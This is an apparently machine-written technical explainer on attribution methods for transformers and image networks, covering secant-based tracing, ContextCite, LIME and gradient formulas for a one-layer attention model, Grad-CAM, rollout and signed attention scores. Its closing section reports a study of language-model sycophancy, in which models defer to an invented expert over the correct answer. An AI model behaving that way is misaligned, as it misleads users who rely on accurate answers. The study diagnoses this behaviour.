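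It then works backwards from the response, as ordinary gradient calculation does, but replaces each derivative with the slope of the straight line between the two runs, called a secant. If an activation's input goes from a₀ in the reference to a₁ in the original, and its output from h₀ to h₁, the secant slope is

(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀).

For example, the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a derivative of zero at x = 2, but its secant from 0 to 2 has a slope of ½. Multiplying this slope by the input change of 2 gives 1, the actual change in the output.

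Attention multiplies weights P by values V, and both differ between the two runs. With Δ for original minus reference, and 0 for the reference run, the change in the output is

Δ(PV) = P₀ΔV + ΔP·V₀ + ΔPΔV.

The first term comes from the change in the values and the second from the change in the weights. The last term is nonzero only when both change, and DeltaTrace gives half of it to each. Suppose a token's attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from +1 to −3. The output falls from 0.2 to −1.8, a change of −2, and the three terms are −0.8, +0.4 and −1.6. After the split, the value's score is −1.6 and the weight's score is −0.4. If all of the last term went to the value, the weight's score would be +0.4.

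The share that goes to the attention weights continues back through the softmax, using a rule based on both runs that accounts for how raising one weight lowers the others. The products of queries and keys are split equally, like the products of weights and values. A word such as "but" can therefore get credit for redirecting attention, which it doesn't get in CP-LRP or DecompX.

When the calculation reaches the input, each entry of a token's embedding has a slope m. DeltaTrace multiplies it by the difference Δe between the original embedding and that of the end-of-sequence token, then adds up the products for each token:

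A(i) = m(i) · Δe(i), with Σᵢ A(i) = ΔF.

The scores can be positive or negative, and their total is exact because every step preserves the amount it divides. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens it explains.

If someone scores only one token, that token gets the entire difference, so its score equals its leave-one-out effect with the end-of-sequence token as the replacement. With several tokens, the measured change determines only the sum of their scores. Liang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on most of their benchmark tasks, but several of the choices that determine the individual scores are still conventions.

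One choice is the reference, a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens. Such a prompt is unlike ordinary text, so Hase and colleagues' objection applies to it, and a different token could change the scores. Another choice is to mask all the chosen tokens together, which doesn't measure the effect of masking any one of them. The equal split of ΔPΔV is also a choice, as the example with the attention weight shows. For layers that use a form of recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention, Liang and colleagues similarly average the results of making the changes in two different orders.

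The equal split resembles a Shapley value, but DeltaTrace applies it to each operation inside the network rather than to the words. Its scores can therefore depend on how the network arranges a calculation. One example, from You and colleagues, is the product of 2, 3 and 4. With a reference of zero, DeltaTrace gives the same scores as AttnLRP, and these change with the order of multiplication. The Shapley value of each input is 8 whatever the order.

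### Long contexts

For a prompt with thousands of words, one run per word usually takes too much compute. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute by scoring whole sentences. It keeps each sentence of the context with a probability of one half, deletes the others and computes the probability p that the model would still produce the original response. After repeating this several times, it fits a linear model to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its attribution.

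Since most responses depend on only a few sentences, ContextCite uses Lasso to set many coefficients to zero, so it needs few runs. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs with deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one.

A linear model suits that example, but it would have the same problem with "not bad" as LIME. ContextCite has no proximity weights, so each coefficient roughly estimates a sentence's average effect when half of the other sentences are missing. If two sentences interacted like "not" and "bad", a sentence's coefficient could have the opposite sign from its leave-one-out score. The random deletions help with redundancy, because one of two duplicate sentences is often absent when the other is present.

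A positive coefficient means that the sentence made the response more likely, not that it supports what the response claims. If a model makes a false statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence should still get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shows users where the error came from.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates leave-one-out scores directly. The method gives each token a removal strength between 0 (present) and 1 (removed), which controls how much attention to the token is masked. This makes the score a smooth function of the strengths. The method approximates this function with a Taylor series, a sum of terms built from the function's derivatives at the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first-order terms for all tokens. For the higher-order terms, the method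 changes all the strengths at once in random directions and combines the resulting derivatives into estimates for single tokens. It then computes exact scores for the tokens with the most uncertain estimates.

The number of model calls depends on the acceptable error, not on the prompt's length, although each call takes more compute than an ordinary run. The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability. They tested this condition on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, using one prompt with 12 short passages. The estimated terms shrank over the four orders they examined, but only after they set aside the passage that contained the answer and measured its effect exactly. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that 12 direct runs may be faster at this size.

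Even if the method works on long prompts, it still gives redundant evidence a score of zero, as leave-one-out does. Its signs are also reliable only for effects larger than the error. If an estimate of +0.02 could be off by 0.05, the passage may either support or oppose the response.

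## The three families compared on a one-layer model

Tracing why two methods give the same word different signs is hard in a full transformer. Lopardo and colleagues studied a model small enough that they could write its attention, gradient and LIME scores as formulas using the same few quantities.

### The model

The model has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer. Each head computes attention weights from the classification token's query and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. The linear layer turns each head's average into a number, and the output f is the mean of these numbers.

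For a single head, let v(t) be the value vector of the token at position t and W the weights of the final layer. Then

f = Σₜ α(t) c(t), with c(t) = W · v(t).

The number c(t) is the output the model would give if all the attention went to token t. Jain and Wallace's models had a logit of the same form, but their hidden states mixed information from neighbouring words. In the one-layer model, v(t) depends only on the token and its position, so c(t) can be attributed to a single word.

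With several heads, each has its own α and c, and the model averages the products αc across heads. Suppose one head gives "dull" a weight of 0.8 with c = 0, and another gives it a weight of 0.1 with c = −6. The word's contribution is the mean of 0 and −0.6, which is −0.3. Its average attention weight is 0.45, but most of that comes from the first head, where the word contributes nothing.

### The gradient formula

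Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient of f with respect to the embedding of token t. For one head it is

∇f = α(t) WᵥᵀWᵀ + (α(t)/√d) · (c(t) − f) · Wₖᵀq.

The matrices Wᵥ and Wₖ turn an embedding into a value and a key, q is the classification token's query, and d is the dimension of the keys. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

The term before the plus sign is the effect through the value, which is the attention weight times the direction in which changing the embedding raises c(t) fastest. The term after it is the effect through the key. Changing the embedding also changes how much attention the token gets, and any extra attention comes from the other tokens. Extra attention therefore raises the output only if c(t) is above the average, f.

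Both parts contain α(t), so a token with very little attention tends to have a small gradient. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why attention weights and gradients correlate, but warn that it may not hold in deeper models. The attention weight doesn't determine the sign of either part.

To get gradient×input, we take the dot product of this gradient with the embedding. The model adds no constants to its keys and values, so the result is simply

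G×I(t) = α(t) c(t) + α(t) (c(t) − f) a(t),

where a(t) is the attention logit, the scaled dot product that goes into the softmax.

### The LIME formula

LIME is harder to analyse because it removes many words at once, here by replacing them with an "unknown" token. Theorem 5.1 approximates the coefficient that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. For one head and a word that occurs once, it is

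LIME(t) ≈ (3/2) · [α(t) c(t) − αₕ(t) cₕ(t)].

The subscript h stands for the unknown token, so cₕ(t) is that token's final-layer score at position t, and αₕ(t) is the attention it would get at that position if it filled every position. The coefficient is 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and the contribution the unknown token would make in its place.

The theorem assumes a wide proximity kernel, weak regularisation, and values and attention scores that stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes a long document of T_max^ε words, all different, where T_max is the length of the longest input the model accepts and ε is between 0 and 1.

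The main text gives the error as order T_max raised to the larger of 2 − ε and 3/2, which would grow with T_max and make the formula useless. The proof in the appendix instead has errors of order T_max^(−3/2) and T_max^(ε−2), so the exponent should be the negative of the smaller of 2 − ε and 3/2.

Gradient×input and the LIME formula both contain the product α(t)c(t), where α(t) is the word's attention weight and c(t) is the final layer applied to the word's value vector. I'll call this product the word's direct contribution. Attention alone leaves out c(t), which determines the contribution's sign. If c(t) is zero, the word has no direct effect on the output, however large its attention weight.

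Under the LIME formula, the choice of replacement can also reverse the sign of a word's attribution. If a word contributes −0.4 and the unknown token would contribute −0.6, the difference is 0.2, and LIME gives the word 1.5 × 0.2 = +0.3. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the replacement's embedding carefully.

### A worked example

Consider a text of three words and a model with one head. The attention weights and the values of c are invented:

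| Word | α | c | Direct contribution, αc | Effect of a higher attention logit, α(c − f) | Effect of the word's presence, α(c − f)/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| dull | 0.3 | −2 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.81 |
| charming | 0.1 | +5 | +0.50 | +0.51 | +0.57 |

The direct contributions add up to f = −0.1, so the model narrowly classifies the text as unfavourable. Attention ranks "plot" first and "charming" last, but "plot" contributes nothing directly, and the contribution of "charming" almost cancels that of "dull".

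The fifth column is the derivative of f with respect to each attention logit. The last column is the leave-one-out score, which is the original output minus the output after deleting the word and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. Deleting "dull", for example, leaves weights of about 0.86 and 0.14 and an output of +0.71, so the score is −0.1 − 0.71 = −0.81.

"Plot" has a leave-one-out score of +0.15 even though its value adds nothing. It takes 60% of the attention away from the other two words, which would give an output of −0.25 on their own. If those words averaged +2 instead, "plot" would reduce the output from 2 to 0.8, and its score would be −1.2. A neutral word that attracts attention therefore gets the opposite sign from the rest of the text.

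When c is zero, a word makes no direct contribution, whatever its attention weight, but removing the word can still change the output. This complicates one of the advantages that Lopardo and colleagues claim for LIME, which is that the attention weight has no influence when c is zero.

Gradient×input has a different problem, because it depends on the attention logits as well as the weights. Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce the weights in the table, and so do logits of 0, −0.69 and −1.79. "Charming" scores +0.50 in the first case and −0.41 in the second, although the weights, the values and the output are identical.

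The negative score is an extrapolation error. Gradient×input estimates the effect of having the word instead of a zero embedding, which has a logit of 0. "Charming" has a logit of −1.79, so it receives less attention than the zero embedding would. The formula subtracts 0.51 for each unit of that difference, or 0.91 in total, which is more than the word's direct contribution of 0.50. Actually replacing the word's embedding with zeros would lower the output from −0.1 to −0.4, so the correct score for that comparison is +0.30.

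### Direct contribution and competition for attention

There are two simple ways to remove a word from this model. Setting its value to zero keeps all the attention weights and removes αc from the output, so it tests the sign of c. Deleting the token also redistributes its attention to the other words, so it tests the sign of c − f.

Suppose two words each have a weight of 0.5, with c = 4 for the first and c = 1 for the second. The output is 2.5. Setting the second word's value to zero lowers the output to 2, which gives the word a score of +0.5. Deleting the word instead gives the first word all the weight and raises the output to 4, for a score of −1.5. The signs differ because the second word's c is positive but smaller than the first's.

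The signs differ whenever c lies between 0 and f. In a strongly favourable review, this happens with neutral-to-mild words. For example, "decent" might add a little to the score through its value while taking attention away from "superb". Whether "decent" supported the verdict depends on whether we mean its direct contribution, which is how its content pushed the output, or the effect of deleting it. A leave-one-out test would count a positive attribution as wrong even though it correctly describes the direct contribution.

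*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues for zeroing a token's value vector to measure how much another token draws on it. Removing the token from the input would also change queries and keys, so it is an unreliable way to study how the original model mixed information. The paper's method, Value Zeroing, changes only the value vector and measures the effect on another position's vector after the complete layer. This is reasonable for tracing content, but for explaining a prediction it leaves out part of a word's effect, because the word also takes attention from others. Value Zeroing scores have no sign because they are cosine distances, as *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) explains.

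The difference c − f also matters during training. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that gradient descent raises a token's attention logit if its value is more useful than the attention-weighted average and lowers it if less useful. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same rule. If the correct label for the three-word text were "favourable", a training step would raise the logit of "plot" as well as "charming", because "plot" contributes 0, which is above the average of −0.1.

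A word can therefore gain attention merely because it does less harm than the average. This may be one reason neutral words end up with large weights, but the example covers only one step for one head. The same step also changes the values, and *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* shows that each value adapts to the positions that attend to it most.

### What the LIME formula leaves out

The formula in Theorem 5.1 has no c − f term, even though LIME removes words and so frees the attention they received. Two simple cases suggest that the formula needs correcting.

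In the first case, every token, including the unknown one, has c = 2, but the attention weights differ. The output is 2 whichever words LIME removes, so every coefficient should be zero. The formula instead gives 3(α − αₕ), which is zero only for words that receive the same attention as the unknown token.

The proof treats a word's effect on the attention that each other token gets as negligible. Each of these effects is indeed tiny, but a long text has many of them, and together they can be as large as the main term. For a single replacement in a long text, a first-order calculation gives

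α(c − f) − αₕ(cₕ − f).

This differs from the bracket in the theorem by the term f(α − αₕ). Omitting this term matters little if the output is close to zero compared with the words' own scores, or if the word and its replacement receive similar attention, but it can otherwise change a sign.

In the other case, all the attention weights are equal and stay equal when LIME replaces words. The output is then a sum with a separate term for each word, which a linear model can fit perfectly, so LIME returns α(c − cₕ), without the factor of 3/2. The extra factor seems to come from a step in the proof that treats all numbers of removed words as equally likely, even given that a particular word survived. A word is more likely to survive when LIME removes few words, and accounting for this turns 3/2 into 1. A constant factor doesn't affect the signs or the ranking, so this error is less serious than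 the missing competition.

### Two numbers for each word

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that one score per word can't describe a transformer. Their proof uses repeated words. Attention averages its values, so in a model without position information, "perfect perfect perfect" gives the same output as "perfect". If each word added a fixed amount, the output would rise with every repetition.

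They also trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which do encode positions, on artificial texts in which each word added a fixed amount to the log odds of a positive label. The word "perfect" added 1.5. On texts that repeated only this word, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple feed-forward networks learned the relationship reasonably well. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were above 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones.

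The proof shows that no single set of word scores works for all texts. LIME's linear explanation only has to hold for small changes to one text, and the proof doesn't show that it must be poor there.

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the linear model with SLALOM, which has the same form as the one-head model above. It gives each word a value, corresponding to c, and an importance, corresponding to the attention logit. In the worked example, running the model on single words gives values of 0 for "plot", −2 for "dull" and +5 for "charming". Running it on "dull charming" gives −0.25, so "dull" must get 75% of the attention. Together, the values and importances predict the effect of every deletion, including the +0.15 for "plot".

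Tests on real classifiers measured how well each explanation predicted the change in output when up to ten random tokens were removed. The version of SLALOM designed for this purpose had up to 70% less squared error than its closest competitor, a form of LRP. The advantage disappeared in a test that used only the ranking of the words, where SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032.

To get that ranking, Leemann and colleagues reduce the two numbers to one. They correctly derive α(c − f) as the rate of change in the output as a word's presence increases, but then drop f because it is the same for every word. This isn't valid, because f is multiplied by each word's α. For the words with c = 4 and c = 1, the full expression gives +0.75 and −0.75, while the shortened one, αc, gives +2 and +0.5. The shortened scores measure direct contributions and, like Theorem 5.1, leave out competition.

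SLALOM also can't represent some phrases. Its prediction for two words is a weighted average of their separate scores, so it can't reproduce the "not bad" example, in which the phrase scores higher than either word alone.

### From one layer to six

Lopardo and colleagues trained their one-layer model on IMDb reviews and compared the coefficients predicted by Theorem 5.1 with those from the LIME software. They report a very good match for one negative review of 99 tokens, and satisfactory results for documents of a few dozen tokens. Across the full test set, which included reviews with repeated words, the average distance between the predicted and actual coefficients was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219.

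This distance combines the errors for all the words in a review. It could come from errors of about 0.08 on each of 99 words, or from an error of about 0.8 on one word. The paper doesn't report how large the coefficients typically were, so the distance alone can't show how often the formula gets a sign wrong.

The small model has no feed-forward block, residual connection or layer normalisation. In a real transformer, a word no longer has a fixed c, because the model applies nonlinear steps and mixes words across layers.

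Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads, which reached 82.22% accuracy on IMDb. For one negative review, the average attention in the first layer correlated at −0.424 with the LIME coefficients and at 0.672 with their absolute values. They attribute the negative correlation to the model's negative prediction. Words with high attention presumably tended to push the prediction toward negative, while in a favourable review they might push it toward positive. If so, first-layer attention partly tracked the size of LIME's coefficients, while their sign depended on the text. This comparison covers only one review and uses LIME as the standard.

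Other small models show that attention can be uninformative even about the size of a token's effect. In slides from a 2025 talk, Lopardo and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which a one-layer model counts how often each letter occurs in a sequence. Training can produce two very different solutions. In one, every position in "DATAIAIAIA" gives itself about 40% of its attention and every other position about 7%, whichever letters they contain. The count for an "A" depends on where the other "A"s are, but the attention weights don't distinguish those positions from the rest.

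## Methods that remove or restore the sign

The softmax in a standard transformer gives attention weights no sign. Gradients and relevance scores have one, but many popular methods remove it, either from the finished scores or partway through the calculation:

| Method | Formula | Where the sign disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | abs(∂f/∂x) | In the finished score |
| Gradient norm | √Σ(∂f/∂x)² | When an embedding's entries become one number |
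| Squared gradient | mean of (∂f/∂x)² | Before averaging |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ w(k) F(k)) | In the finished heat map |
| Positive attention gradients | I + meanₕ(ReLU(∂f/∂A) ⊙ A) | In every layer, before averaging over heads |
| Guided backpropagation | r(l−1) = W M ReLU(r(l)) | At every hidden layer |
| z⁺ rule | R(i) = Σⱼ z⁺(i, j) / Σₖ z⁺(k, j) · R(j) | In every layer |

Here f is the target score, F(k) is a feature map in an image network, and A is a head's attention matrix. The signal r(l) reaches layer l on the way back from the output. W holds the layer's weights, and M blocks units that were inactive in the forward pass. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and z⁺ equals a contribution z if it is positive and zero otherwise.

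### Removing the sign at the end

Absolute values, norms and squares measure how strongly the output responds to a feature, but not the direction of the response. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose squares so that positive and negative gradients couldn't cancel. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, multiplied attention by absolute gradients to remove the classifier's influence and see only which parts of a picture a vision transformer attends to. The resulting maps marked the objects but didn't distinguish one class from another.

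Grad-CAM removes the sign with a ReLU as its last step. It works on feature maps, each of which records where in the picture a certain visual pattern occurs. Each map gets a weight, which is the average gradient of the class logit over the map's Z positions:

w(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂F(k, i, j).

Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) include this step because they are only interested in features with a positive influence on the class, and negative pixels probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less accurately.

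Good localisation is better evidence that a heat map is plausible than that it is faithful. Localisation tests compare the map with boxes that people have drawn around objects. If a dog in the picture lowers the logit for "cat", a faithful map should mark the dog as evidence against "cat", but marking the dog doesn't help locate the cat.

Suppose the totals for "cat" are +3 on the cat and −2 on the dog, while those for "dog" are −1 on the cat and +4 on the dog. After the ReLU, the map for "cat" has 3 and 0, and the map for "dog" has 0 and 4. The maps still differ because the class-specific weighting came before the ReLU. But the zero on the dog in the "cat" map could mean either that the dog counted against "cat" or that it had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues also run Grad-CAM with negated gradients, which highlights the regions that count against a class.

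*Grad-CAM++* (2017) applies a ReLU earlier, to the gradient at each position, because positive gradients indicate features that increase the class score. Suppose a feature map has gradients of +1 and −3 at two equally weighted positions. Grad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of −1, but the earlier ReLU changes the weight to +0.5, so a pattern that on balance lowers the class score adds to the class's heat map.

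Removing negative values with a ReLU may do little harm when the aim is to find enough evidence for a class. When the network was given only the highlighted parts of ImageNet photographs, its confidence fell by an average of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. The two methods also weight positions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ReLU.

### Removing the sign in every layer

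An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvnet, an older visualisation method, instead blocks negative gradients, and guided backpropagation applies both restrictions. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain that the ordinary LRP rule gave noisy heat maps, so its developers separated positive from negative influences. The z⁺ rule, a variant of LRP, divides a unit's relevance among only the inputs that raised its value and produces much clearer heat maps.

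A small network shows what these rules discard. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and f = h₁ − h₂. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −2 |
| Gradient×input | +3 | −2 |
| Guided backpropagation | +1 | −1 |
| z⁺ rule | +1 | 0 |

Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3, so gradient×input gives x₂ a score of the correct size and sign. The z⁺ rule gives it a score of zero. The input x₂ lowers the output both by lowering h₁, which supports the output, and by raising h₂, which opposes it. Guided backpropagation includes only the effect through h₁.

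Guided backpropagation can give an input a negative score, as it does here, so *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) slightly overstates the limitation when it describes Deconvnet and guided backpropagation as unable to identify negative influence. But the score leaves out every effect that passes through a hidden unit with a negative gradient. If x₂ affected the output only through h₂, its score would be zero.

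### How positive-only rules lose the class

*When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Sixt and colleagues, shows that using a positive-only rule in every layer can erase the difference between classes. The z⁺ rule passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing it back through the whole network multiplies it by the product of these matrices.

Each multiplication by a non-negative matrix averages the possible patterns of relevance, so they become more alike. After many layers the product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one column. Any relevance at the top then produces the same pattern at the input, apart from its overall strength. Explanations for "cat" and "dog" start from different relevance in the last layer but end as nearly the same heat map. The map still depends on the picture, because the picture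 determines the entries of the matrices.

Multiplying non-negative layer matrices brings the columns of the product closer together only if the layers also mix information. The identity matrix, for example, has no negative entries, but multiplying it by itself leaves its columns unchanged. The theorem includes conditions that rule out such exceptions.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. They explained a randomly chosen class instead of the predicted one, replaced trained weights with random ones starting from the last layer, and sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through the network to see whether each pair became parallel. They conclude that, of the modified backward rules they studied, only DeepLIFT's explanations depend on the later layers. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input and keeps negative contributions.

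The argument doesn't apply to plain gradients, whose matrices contain negative entries that can keep different patterns distinct. It also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM passes gradients back through only the last few layers and removes the sign once, at the end.

The rank-one argument doesn't apply to guided backpropagation either, because its backward matrices still contain negative weights. Yet it has the same problem in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a picture containing both animals.

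Zheng and colleagues propose an explanation for both kinds of rule. In a network with one hidden layer, the ReLU keeps only units whose weight vectors have a positive dot product with the input. A backward pass that combines these vectors with positive coefficients produces a vector that points roughly along the input. They prove that with random weights and enough hidden units, the heat map approximates the input.

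Suppose a two-dimensional input activates four units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie at ±22.5° and ±67.5° from the input. If the output adds the units at +22.5° and −67.5° and subtracts the other two, the gradient is perpendicular to the input. Guided backpropagation drops the two subtracted units, so its result is only 22.5° from the input.

This would explain why such maps look convincing and hardly change when someone randomises the network's weights, since they largely reproduce the input image. Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as the input information the model uses to decide. That interpretation seems too generous, because their proof shows that an untrained network produces the same alignment.

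### Convergence in attention rollout

Attention rollout multiplies non-negative matrices too. If the residual connection and the attention output count equally, each layer's mixed matrix and the final result are

M(l) = ½(I + A(l)), rollout = M(L) · M(L−1) · … · M(1),

where A(l) is the layer's attention averaged over heads and I is the identity matrix. The version that Cui and colleagues describe leaves out the ½, which changes only the scale. Each row of the result contains one output position's scores for all the input positions, and a classifier's explanation uses the row for the classification token.

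Suppose a text has two positions and every layer has the mixed matrix

M = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]].

After one layer, the first input has a weight of 0.9 for the first output position and 0.2 for the second, a difference of 0.7. Each further layer multiplies the difference by 0.7, so after 12 layers it is 0.7¹² ≈ 0.014. The weights on the two inputs are then about (0.671, 0.329) for the first position and (0.657, 0.343) for the second, so both positions get almost the same explanation.

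Real layers have different matrices. With two positions, the difference after several layers is the product of the layers' differences, so it shrinks quickly if the layers mix a lot and slowly if they mix little. If each layer's difference were 0.98, for example, 0.78 would remain after 12 layers. Describing the mixing in larger matrices takes more than one number, but their rows also converge if the layers keep mixing positions enough.

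The rows of the rollout matrix converge to a row that depends mainly on the early layers. Suppose we add a layer where both positions attend only to the second one, with the mixed matrix [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]]. At the top of the network, this layer only averages two almost equal rows, so the first input still gets about 0.66. At the bottom, it halves the first input's score to about 0.33. Rollout can therefore rank the words almost independently of the later layers, much as the z⁺ rule does with image regions.

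In a language model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, rollout also favours the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so none of its score passes to other tokens. With M = [[1, 0], [0.3, 0.7]] in all 12 layers, rollout assigns 98.6% of the second position's score to the first token, regardless of what the words mean.

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *AttCAT* that nearly uniform attention in some deeper layers cancels the differences rollout has accumulated. Even if those differences survived, rollout would give the same map for a favourable and an unfavourable verdict, because it uses no information about the class.

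### Restoring the sign with gradients

Multiplying an attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight brings in both the class and a sign:

α · ∂f/∂α.

In the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, ∂f/∂α is c, the score the word would produce if it had all the attention. Attention×gradient is therefore αc, the word's direct contribution. "Dull" gets −0.60, "charming" gets +0.50 and "plot" gets zero. Like any measure of direct contribution, attention×gradient leaves out competition between words for attention. The gradient is calculated by changing one weight while the others stay fixed, although softmax makes them change together.

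In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a rule that computes these products in every layer, sets the negative ones to zero with a ReLU, averages over heads and multiplies the layers as rollout does. Cui and colleagues trace the ReLU to an earlier method from Chefer's group, which kept only positive values to resemble positive relevance. They add that keeping only positive values may have been the most direct way to highlight regions relevant to the chosen class.

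The gradients in this rule depend on the class, so removing negative values in every layer doesn't necessarily erase information about the class, as the z⁺ rule can. But removing them before averaging over heads can make a word that counts against the class appear to support it. Suppose two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, and the gradients are +2 and −3. The products are +1 and −1.5, and their mean is −0.25. The ReLU changes the −1.5 to 0, so the mean becomes +0.5.

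Cui and colleagues drop the ReLU and keep the signed gradients. In pictures with two kinds of object, the object of the class being explained got positive scores and the other got negative ones. In pictures with only one object, the signed maps failed to cover it properly. They attribute this to the lack of a clear competing class. With 1,000 classes, the other 999 classes pull attention in many directions, and the combined direction may even point to the background.

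To add a competing object, they attached a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, then removed patches in order of their scores. The signed method and Chefer and colleagues' rule did about equally well when the highest-scoring patches were removed first. The signed method did clearly better when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first, because it started with the zebra, and removing that initially improved recognition of the other object. This is good evidence that the method can identify an opposing object, but the test guarantees that every picture contains one.

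Comparing a class with a rival can also help, without a second picture. Cui and colleagues' target is the difference between the two classes' logits, divided by the first logit. For a bird labelled "kite" that the model classified as a bald eagle, the map marked the white head as evidence for "kite". They then found many bald eagles among the training pictures labelled "kite". The plain difference between the logits, which they also allow, is a safer target. If the second logit is negative, raising the first lowers the divided version, which reverses the meaning of the sign.

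Multiplying signed scores across layers can also make a negative contribution look positive. Suppose "dull" passes a value of −2 to the position of "plot" with a weight of 0.5, and the classification token attends to that position with a weight of 0.5. This route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 to the target score. Attention×gradient is −0.5 in both layers, because the gradient for each attention weight includes the other weight and the value. Multiplying the two scores gives "dull" a score of (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25, the same as if its value were +2.

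Other routes also contribute to a word's score, so the total may still have the correct sign, as it did for the opposing objects in Cui and colleagues' pictures. But the example shows that keeping the signs within each layer doesn't guarantee a correct sign at the end.

AttCAT avoids this by adding up the layers instead of multiplying them. If x(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, its score is

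AttCAT(i) = Σₗ meanₕ [α(i, l, h) · (∂f/∂x(i, l) · x(i, l))].

The part in round brackets is gradient×input for the hidden vector, and α is the token's attention weight. The design comes from Grad-CAM, but Qiang and colleagues leave out the final ReLU so that the score shows direction as well as size. AttCAT combined attention with signed scores four years before Cui and colleagues, who describe their method as the first to assign positive and negative attention together.

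The attention weight in AttCAT is never negative, so it changes only the size of each layer's term. The sign comes from gradient×input and can be wrong for the same reasons, such as extrapolating a local slope too far. The hidden vector at "dull" may also contain information from other words, so its score may partly reflect those words. If the classifier uses only the classification token, every other token's last-layer term is zero, because changing its final vector can't affect the output.

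*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) also combines several of these parts. The method multiplies attention weights by the norms of the value vectors, uses the attention gradient to make the result specific to a class, and averages over noisy copies of the image. The weights and norms are non-negative, so any information about sign must come from the gradient.

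SLALOM, the two-number explanation that Leemann and colleagues proposed, doesn't rely on gradients for its sign. With each token's value v and importance s, its prediction is

f = Σᵢ exp(s(i)) v(i) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)).

The exponential turns every importance into a positive weight, so only the value determines whether a token's direct contribution is positive or negative. As in the one-layer model, that sign can differ from the sign of the effect of deleting the token.

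### Attention weights that can be negative

Some newer architectures allow attention weights below zero. The Differential Transformer, which researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University introduced in 2024, computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other:

α(t) = α₁(t) − λ α₂(t),

where λ is a learned number. The purpose is to cancel attention that both sets give to irrelevant text. If the first set gives "dull" 0.1, the second gives it 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the final weight is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

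The sign of a word's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, so a negative weight alone doesn't show that the word lowered the score. If "dull" would lower the score by 2 at full attention, a weight of −0.1 makes its contribution (−0.1) × (−2) = +0.2. Brunner and colleagues' effective attention can be misread in the same way, because it can be negative even when the model's actual weights are positive.

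### The case for positive-only scores

Keeping only positive scores can be reasonable when someone wants to know only what supported an answer. Positive scores are also easier to turn into percentages, because they can't cancel. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in the most detail, in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user or an authority at the expense of accuracy.

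Their prompts combined a multiple-choice question with an invented expert who endorsed a wrong answer. They tested five models of about 8 billion parameters on 855 combinations of question and wrong claim, each in six layouts. Using integrated gradients of the chosen answer's logit, they calculated the expert text's share of the positive scores:

share = P(expert) / (P(expert) + P(question)),

where P is the sum of the positive scores in that part of the prompt. The share was higher when the model followed the expert than when it answered correctly in 29 of 30 configurations, and the difference was statistically significant in 24.

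About half of the 2.44 million tokens they scored had negative scores. The largest negative ones were overwhelmingly punctuation, function words such as "the" and "of", and formatting. No word about the expert's credentials or the subject of the question was among the 25 most negative tokens for any model. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for ignoring negative scores. They also report that an index based on net scores separated the two kinds of answer significantly in only 31 of 75 configurations, compared with 57 of 75 for the positive-only index. (The main experiment has only 30 configurations.)

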